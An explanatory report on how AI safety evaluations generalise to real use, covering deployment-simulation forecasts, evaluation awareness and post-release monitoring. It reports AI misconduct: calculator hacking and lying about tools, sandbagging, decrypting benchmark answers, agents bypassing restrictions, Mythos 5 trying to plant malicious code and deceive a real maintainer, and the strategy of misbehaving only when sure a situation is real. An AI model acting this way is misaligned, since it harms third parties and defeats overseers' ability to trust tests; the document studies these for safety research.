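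A claim that follows the guidelines' reporting template would include these limits, and any wider claim would need more evidence. For METR's first trial, the claim might be that, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks when they had access to early-2025 AI tools than when they worked without generative AI.

The result can also depend on when researchers measure it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, distinguish how well people perform with AI from how well they perform without it after a period of use. A student might solve more problems with a chatbot but learn less, and a trial that ended with the lesson would record only the improvement in problem-solving. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe 28 deployments in which good test scores did not lead to matching benefits for people. These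 cases show how the gaps arise, but not how common they are.

### A trial across several contexts

A multi-context trial would repeat the random assignment in several places and measure how much the effect varies between them, as a meta-analysis does for AUROCs. Suppose a developer can recruit 4,000 people. Suppose also that access to a model raises the share of correct decisions from about 50% to 60% on average, and that this 10-point effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across contexts.

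If all 4,000 people come from one context and half of them have access, sampling error is only about 1.6 points. But the result typically differs from the average effect across contexts by √(8² + 1.6²), or 8.2 points. With 400 people in each of ten contexts, sampling error in each is about 5 points, and the error in the average falls to √((8² + 5²) / 10), or 3 points.

If the ten contexts gave an average effect of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from about 3 to 17 points, and the prediction interval for a new context from about −10 to 30. The developer would have good evidence that the model helps on average, but could not promise that it would help at a particular clinic. If the true effects followed a normal distribution, about one context in ten would do worse with the model than without it.

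Finding out why an effect varies takes many more people than detecting it. For new claims about AI, the guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold than usual (*p* < 0.005) and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At that threshold, detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 330 people in total. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes roughly four times as many (about 1,300).

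The trial should cover contexts that differ in ways likely to affect the result. For eye screening, these differences would include lighting, internet speed and the distance to a specialist. Random assignment within each clinic prevents differences between clinics from being mistaken for effects of the model. If staff share what they learn, researchers may have to assign whole teams or clinics instead, which requires more teams or clinics. Researchers should also leave some contexts out of the work on prompts and the interface, so that the trial includes places the product was not tuned for.

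Researchers should measure the same main outcome in every context and include everyone who entered the trial in the analysis. Leaving out patients whose photographs were rejected, or users who gave up on a conversation, would hide the failures that a trial with users can reveal. They should also save the conversations and run the model alone on the same cases, as Bean and colleagues did, to find out whether the model or the exchange with the user caused a failure.

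Such a trial might take longer than a developer is willing to delay a release. As a compromise, the developer could test the previous model in many contexts, compare it with the new model in only a few of them, and use the difference to forecast the new model's effect elsewhere. This works only if the difference between the models is similar across contexts, which it was not in Vaid's experiments on cheating.

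## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A randomised trial in several contexts takes months and many volunteers. A developer with an older model already in use can more quickly predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, by running it on conversations that people had with the old one and examining its replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series and compares the predictions with what happened.

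### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI wants a forecast for GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. It removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations and picks user messages from them at random. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply.

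An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories, then finalise the instructions for the grader, another language model that labels each reply. If the grader marks 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000. After release, the same grader labels a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

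OpenAI's usual test uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave a hateful reply to 5.7% of them, but to only 0.039% of messages in real use. The 5.7% figure can help compare models, but it doesn't estimate how often users would see such a reply. A simulated rate does estimate this, so it can turn out to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine included inventing a tool's output and claiming to be working in the background.

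The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the researchers could not have fitted to the outcomes but which came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

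### Which way the rates moved

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Across the three launches, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

Three of the six misses from the hard prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a difference between models, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Simulation did better on extremism because it drew on ordinary conversations, which included some extremist replies. Simulation's only miss was predicting that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

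Simulation predicted the direction of eight of the 14 smaller changes, and the hard prompts predicted nine. Both results are close to guessing, but the direction of a small change rarely matters to a release decision. Nine of the 13 larger changes came from the retrospective forecasts, so the result for larger changes is based mostly on launches whose outcomes were already known.

### Simulation against an assumption of no change

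Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated across categories (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so repeating the old model's rates could also produce a high correlation.

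The researchers therefore registered a comparison with that simple forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues list the rates for every category. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for seven of them.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
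| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The registered score measures how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* labelled replies out of *N*, it is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

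and a lower score is better. Simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (*p* = 0.66).

A few common behaviours decided this result. With scores multiplied by 100,000 for readability, the no-change forecast beat simulation by a total of 65 points. Simulation did worse by 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and better by 97 on lying about tools, so it would have won overall without fabricated facts. The researchers had originally registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the no-change forecast look worse. Before they corrected it, simulation had the better average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

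Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favors simulation, because the no-change forecast is always wrong by at least that factor in the first group. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

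Before release, a developer can see where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in three (calculator hacking, fabricated facts and harassment).

Simulating the old model too would have prevented the false alarm about harassment. The simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, correctly indicating little change. The simulator understated harassment for both models, and comparing two simulations cancels an error they share. The test of direction used this kind of comparison, and OpenAI has since used it in its published forecasts.

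Simulation also predicted rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the uncorrected forecasts from before the release, the advantage was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 was the first model to show what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers report that an audit of the model's simulated replies to old conversations would have found this behavior before release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of it, because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary messages.

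This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective success with a behaviour that was easy to find. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in its sample.

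The same habit produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only three. A developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

### Why the largest forecasts failed

A forecast can be wrong because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulator doesn't reproduce the model's real operating conditions. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes. They ran it in the simulator on prefixes from its own real conversations, so any difference from its real replies came from the simulator. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they compared these simulated replies with the ones GPT-5.4 gave to prefixes from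 GPT-5.2's conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulator generated replies with different software than ChatGPT used. They have since fixed this.

Differences in equipment between hospitals, such as scanners, cause similar problems, but in most of the hospital audits the patients and the equipment changed together. GPT-5.4 can be run on its own conversations in both the simulator and ChatGPT, which is like scanning one hospital's patients on two machines, or in the simulator on two sets of conversations, which is like scanning two hospitals' patients on one machine. Few hospital audits can make either comparison.

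A developer also controls both the simulator and the deployed system, so it can fix a mismatch between them more easily than the maker of a sepsis model can standardise laboratories across the country. It still can't measure the mismatch for a new model before release, because that takes real conversations with the new model, so the best substitute is to measure it for the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. A new model that uses its tools differently could still expose simulator faults that the previous model did not.

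Changes in the conversations had a smaller but not negligible effect. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may be due to changes in ChatGPT's instructions, which OpenAI updates between launches. The researchers had sampled prefixes from long periods, and now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

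### Agents with simulated tools

A chatbot's reply may depend only on the conversation, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. A tester can't let an unreleased agent repeat those actions on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in a simulation based on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff.

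At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation of a task mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the simulation fooled the judge, but it might not fool a better one. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, the simulated version passed as real 42% of the time. Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check, and for GPT-5.4 the two agreed to roughly within the margin of error. The original record also helps less if the new agent takes a different route through the task, as it is likely to do when it misbehaves in a new way.

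OpenAI has since compared one such forecast with real use inside the company. It had predicted from simulations that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored staff use, it found an increase of similar size. This was an easier test than the one for GPT-5.4, because some of the tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

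### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's recent conversations, but an outside evaluator could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

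Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. An outside evaluator with a good audit could therefore have found this behaviour without private data. The forecasts were only somewhat worse when the grader could not read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders seldom see. They were much less accurate for behaviour related to tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so not many of them resemble an agent's work.

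Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge model found any problem in their replies. Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, ranked the 11 models that appeared in both almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know why the rankings agree. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs conduct in serious situations. They suggest that Petri's overall score may instead depend largely on ordinary failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, severe ones.

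Outsiders can use WildChat to make a forecast, but they can't check it without the developer's real rates. All the checks so far used OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were ChatGPT users, so the accuracy of these forecasts for other companies' models is unknown. Other developers could measure it by running the same comparison on their own traffic and publishing the errors, without releasing any private conversations.

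### Keeping a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked only if the measurement stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for the model in April, with a warning that some had significant biases. By July, according to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the actual rates.

The April forecast of harassment for GPT-5.5 was about 56 per 100,000 replies, and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. Most of this apparent improvement must come from changes in the method or the conversations, because when OpenAI simulated both models in July, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. A developer could keep the method constant by saving the old grader and simulator and using them once more after release, even if it has better ones by then.

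Using the same grader before and after release can also hide its errors. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. Errors also matter if they affect one model more than another. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused some facts to be wrongly flagged as fabricated, possibly more for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

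Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so much of the improvement is probably real, but some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the grader missed.

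### Validation at a known site

Deployment simulation mostly resembles testing a new version of a risk model on last month's patients at the hospital that will use it. The ChatGPT forecasts and the later checks involved the same product, many of the same users and the same grader, a few months apart. This is a sensible test for a hospital replacing its own software, but it provides little evidence about how the model would perform at another hospital.

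The study left out much of what would count as another site. It excluded business accounts, companies that build on OpenAI's models, coding agents (apart from the separate test on staff), temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A law firm that sends contracts to GPT-5.4 through its own software falls under several of these exclusions. Even if the forecast rates are right for ChatGPT, they could be off by any factor for the firm.

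New abilities can change what people use a product for, much as moving the model to a new site would. Suppose a model becomes good enough at reading medical scans that people start to upload them. The old conversations contain almost no such requests, so the simulation can't show how the model will handle them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses what happens when users react to the new model. However, early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts.

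The method also misses rare harms, because it simulates too few conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, finding none would still allow a rate as high as three per million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rate for the extra sampling. This could help with rare failures in familiar uses, but it can't produce failures that only arise from kinds of requests nobody has made yet.

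The 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates also give less evidence about the next launch than 60 independent pairs would. They come from three launches of similar models by one company, and a fault in the simulator can affect many categories at once. Three launches are too few to give a useful prediction interval for the fourth.

A forecast can be accurate overall but poor for one deployment context, so a developer could get closer to multi-site validation by forecasting each context separately and checking each forecast after release. A harder test would be to leave one context's conversations out of the simulation and forecast its rate from the others. This would also be more relevant to a use that has no logs.

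## Models that can tell a test from real use

An X-ray classifier gives the same output for the same image whether a researcher is validating it or a doctor is using it. It may learn to identify the hospital, as Zech's pneumonia model did, but it cannot detect that a validation study is under way. A language model can often detect that it is being tested from the instructions, files and tools it is given, and its training data may include descriptions of similar tests. If the model behaves differently as a result, its score can misrepresent its behaviour in real use, even when the test cases match real ones in subject and difficulty.

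### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

"Evaluation awareness" usually refers to both a model's ability to recognise a test and its stated belief that it is in one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating it as several partly related phenomena rather than a single property.

A model recognises a test if it can distinguish the test from real use. It may do this when a researcher asks, but never raise the subject itself. It may also mention the test in its answer or written reasoning, then behave as it would have anyway. Recognition biases a score only if the model acts on it, by doing something it would not have done if it had taken the situation to be real. Measuring this requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without the belief that it is being tested.

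*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured whether six open-weight models recognise a test and, separately, whether they mention it. The researchers gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two to score other prompts. At each model's best layer, these scores separated real chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations no higher than 0.19.

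A developer who only searches a model's reasoning for remarks about tests could therefore miss many cases where the model recognizes a test. It is unclear how many, because an AUROC of 0.7 is modest and the scale may partly reflect the differences in style between real chats and test questions.

A model can also recognize a test and react to it without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that researchers built to add a marker to its output when it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the second statement doesn't rule out a test. Testers who want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test may get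 different results depending on which statement they use.

Training can change what a model says about tests. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI describes "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Later training seemed to reverse the trend in some scenarios. In one that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention the oversight.

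### Measurements on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones (new replies to old conversations) and six groups of traditional tests on three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full record and classified it as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for metagaming.

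| Source of the record | Detector labels it a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
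| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Its near-perfect result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when someone asks. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about them while it worked. On the reward-hacking tests, the detector labelled every record a test, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. (The zeros for the capability tests are less informative, because a model has little reason to think that a mathematics exam measures its alignment.)

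The simulated conversations came close to real ones on all three measures, so evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain much of the error in OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT. However, the tests of scheming and reward hacking had the two most test-like rates in the metagaming column. Developers use these tests to look for the most worrying conduct, and a model's recognizing the test could distort these scores the most.

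### Agents that do worse in tests

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in safety tests than in real situations that called for a similar decision. In both settings, the models were acting as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. The result is the opposite of what most people would expect from a model that recognises a safety test.

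The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved results substantially in opposite directions.

This makes sense if an agent treats an obstacle as part of a puzzle. For example, an agent that finds a notice forbidding changes to a database may look for a way around it if it thinks the test measures persistence. An agent in a real company has less reason to think someone put the notice there as a challenge. The experiment shows that an agent's idea of the objective can change its score, but not that this explains the whole gap. The real situations may also have been easier, even though they called for similar decisions.

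Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, according to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*. Recognising a scenario as artificial did not reliably improve Gemini's conduct, and Gemini took more unethical actions when it read the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. The essay contrasts this with a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misconduct.

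### Errors in both directions

More recent evidence from Anthropic's models also points towards better behaviour in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

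A model that can tell a test from real use can look better or worse in the test than it is, depending on what it takes the test to be for. Suppose an agent breaks a certain rule in 10% of real cases. In a test, it breaks the rule 2% of the time when it correctly identifies the test as one of rule-following, and 30% of the time when it mistakes the test for a puzzle. If it identifies the test correctly in 60% of runs, the measured rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 13%. If the next version identifies the test correctly in 90% of runs but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to about 5%. The developer would report a large improvement, even though the rate in real use is still 10%.

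Capability scores can also be wrong in both directions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of finding obscure facts on the web and decrypted the answers instead of searching, which inflates its score. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's metagaming study included a test in which o3 was told that a score above a threshold would block its release. The share of runs with misaligned actions in this test rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released model.

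To correct for this, a developer needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic's auditors look in a model's internal activity for signs that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would have made otherwise, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

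### A replay of an attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and deceive the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

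The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the case with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

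After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. A section explicitly forbidding attacks worked much better, although the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Recognising that a target is real can thus have as little effect on a model's conduct as recognising a test. The replay also shows why asking a model for its judgement is a poor substitute for watching it work. A questionnaire would have found that Mythos 5 would judge the attack wrong when asked. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in cases where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended on the question,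 and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model accepts weak arguments for whatever lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, and all the ones the models used supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been random, some would have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

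The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures are hard to compare because the models differed in what they suspected. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have behaved better with real tools. The newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, so they might behave worse in real use. Mythos 5 suspected one in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attempts after Mythos 5 is due to better alignment.

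Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but their stated reasons differed. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its main stated reason was that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so its rate could rise wherever an attack is easier.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

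Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. All four came from tests that the same outside partner had built, so they don't show how often such cases occur in other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents and AISI's to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

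In these incidents, models did damage because they treated real systems as part of a test, whereas discussions of evaluation awareness usually concern models that behave well in tests and badly in use. The incidents make it harder to dismiss bad conduct in a simulation by saying that the model knew nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models also say during real use that they are in a simulation, and advise evaluators to count bad conduct in simulations as important evidence of misalignment.

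### The safe-to-dangerous shift

After the incidents, AISI and Anthropic both tightened the security of their tests. That was necessary, but tighter security also makes a test less like real use. According to the "safe-to-dangerous shift" argument, this conflict is unavoidable. A developer who doesn't yet trust a model must limit the harm it can do during a test. A deployed agent is useful only if it can affect the world, and that usually means it can also do some harm. So even the most realistic test differs from real use in at least one way, and a sufficiently capable model could look for that difference.

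Suppose a company is testing an agent that will manage its payments. The company can copy its accounts, emails and software for the test, but it can't let an untrusted agent send a million pounds to a real stranger. A model that would steal if given the chance could wait until it had evidence that a payment had really gone through.

A model could hide misbehaviour from evaluators without classifying every situation correctly. It could behave well whenever a test was possible and misbehave only in the few situations that could not be tests. It would then pass every test, including those it failed to recognise. This strategy requires the ability to be sure that a situation is real, which *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) calls "deployment awareness".

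Measuring that ability is difficult for the same reason. A tester can compare how the model behaves in a scenario that looks like a test and in one that looks like real use. But both scenarios are tests and have to be safe, and a clever model could recognise this and behave well in both. The tester also can't check a measure of this ability against the model's behaviour in real use until the model has been used.

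A hospital's validation study also can't reproduce every condition of later use. But a sepsis model doesn't look for differences between the study and later use, so testing it at more hospitals makes an unexpected failure less likely. More tests of the same kind would provide much less reassurance about a model that did look for those differences.

### Replies to the argument

The argument proves that a difference exists, but it doesn't prove that a given model can find it. For a chatbot, the difference can be very small, because the model produces text in both cases and any harm comes later, when somebody acts on the text. In the measurements on GPT-5.2, the detector was at least 85 times as likely to label a record "real" when it came from real use as when it came from a traditional test. But it was almost equally likely to label real and simulated conversations "real", so the label would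 have been useless to a model trying to misbehave only in real use. A detector with information about simulated conversations might use other clues, though, and agents that use tools have access to many more possible clues.

Current agents check whether they are being tested, but they make mistakes. In one of AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 examined a website's security certificate and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real site. A developer could try to measure this weakness by showing that a model fails to distinguish two scenarios that should be easier to tell apart than a test and real use. But it is hard to know whether they really are easier to tell apart. For example, if every test used past dates, a date in the following year would immediately reveal real use, however closely the tests matched real use in other ways.

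The argument is also mainly about models that hide bad intentions. If a model behaves differently in a test because it misreads the test's purpose, a better test can help even if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI found that when it improved the results of a model built for long tasks on tests based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in production. That supports using such tests to fix known problems, but it can't rule out a model that improves in both settings while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

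Another approach is to accept that models can recognize tests, and train them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. Testers can measure part of it by adding or removing clues that a situation is a test, as peralice did. If a model has hidden intentions, however, passing this check would show only that it behaves consistently in situations that might all be tests.

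Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from the text that models learn from (*Models probably should not know so much about how we train*). A model would then have less knowledge to help it recognize a test. Cam considers this technically feasible but says the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing the text would probably not be enough alone, since o3 increasingly reasoned about grading during a stage of training in which it learned from attempting tasks rather than from reading about them.

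Brazilek and Ornament suggest changing real use instead of the tests. If ordinary deployments contained features typical of safety evaluations, a model with hidden intentions could never be sure that its actions had real effects, and might continue to behave well. They offer this as an idea for discussion and have not tested it. Doubt about what is real might restrain a model waiting for a chance to do harm, but the incidents at AISI and Anthropic suggest a serious risk. A model like Mythos 5, which attacked a real project while calling its maintainer simulated, could become more dangerous if its real surroundings looked more like a test.

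## Monitoring after release

Real use of a model provides evidence that no earlier test could, such as how the model handles requests nobody foresaw. Prospective monitoring means measuring a model on new cases as they arrive, using a method fixed in advance. Even a hospital risk score, which can't detect when it is being tested, needs this monitoring, because a validation study covers a period that has already ended.

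### Why a validation result expires

EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, became less accurate although nobody changed it. In the study of 317,292 operations that Van Calster and colleagues cite, it predicted 1.4 times the actual death rate in 2001 (5.6% predicted, 4.1% actual) and 2.7 times the actual rate in 2011 (7.6% predicted, 2.8% actual).

A single correction would not have lasted. If a hospital with these average rates had scaled down every prediction in 2001 to match actual deaths, the corrected model would have predicted 5.6% mortality in 2011, twice the true rate.

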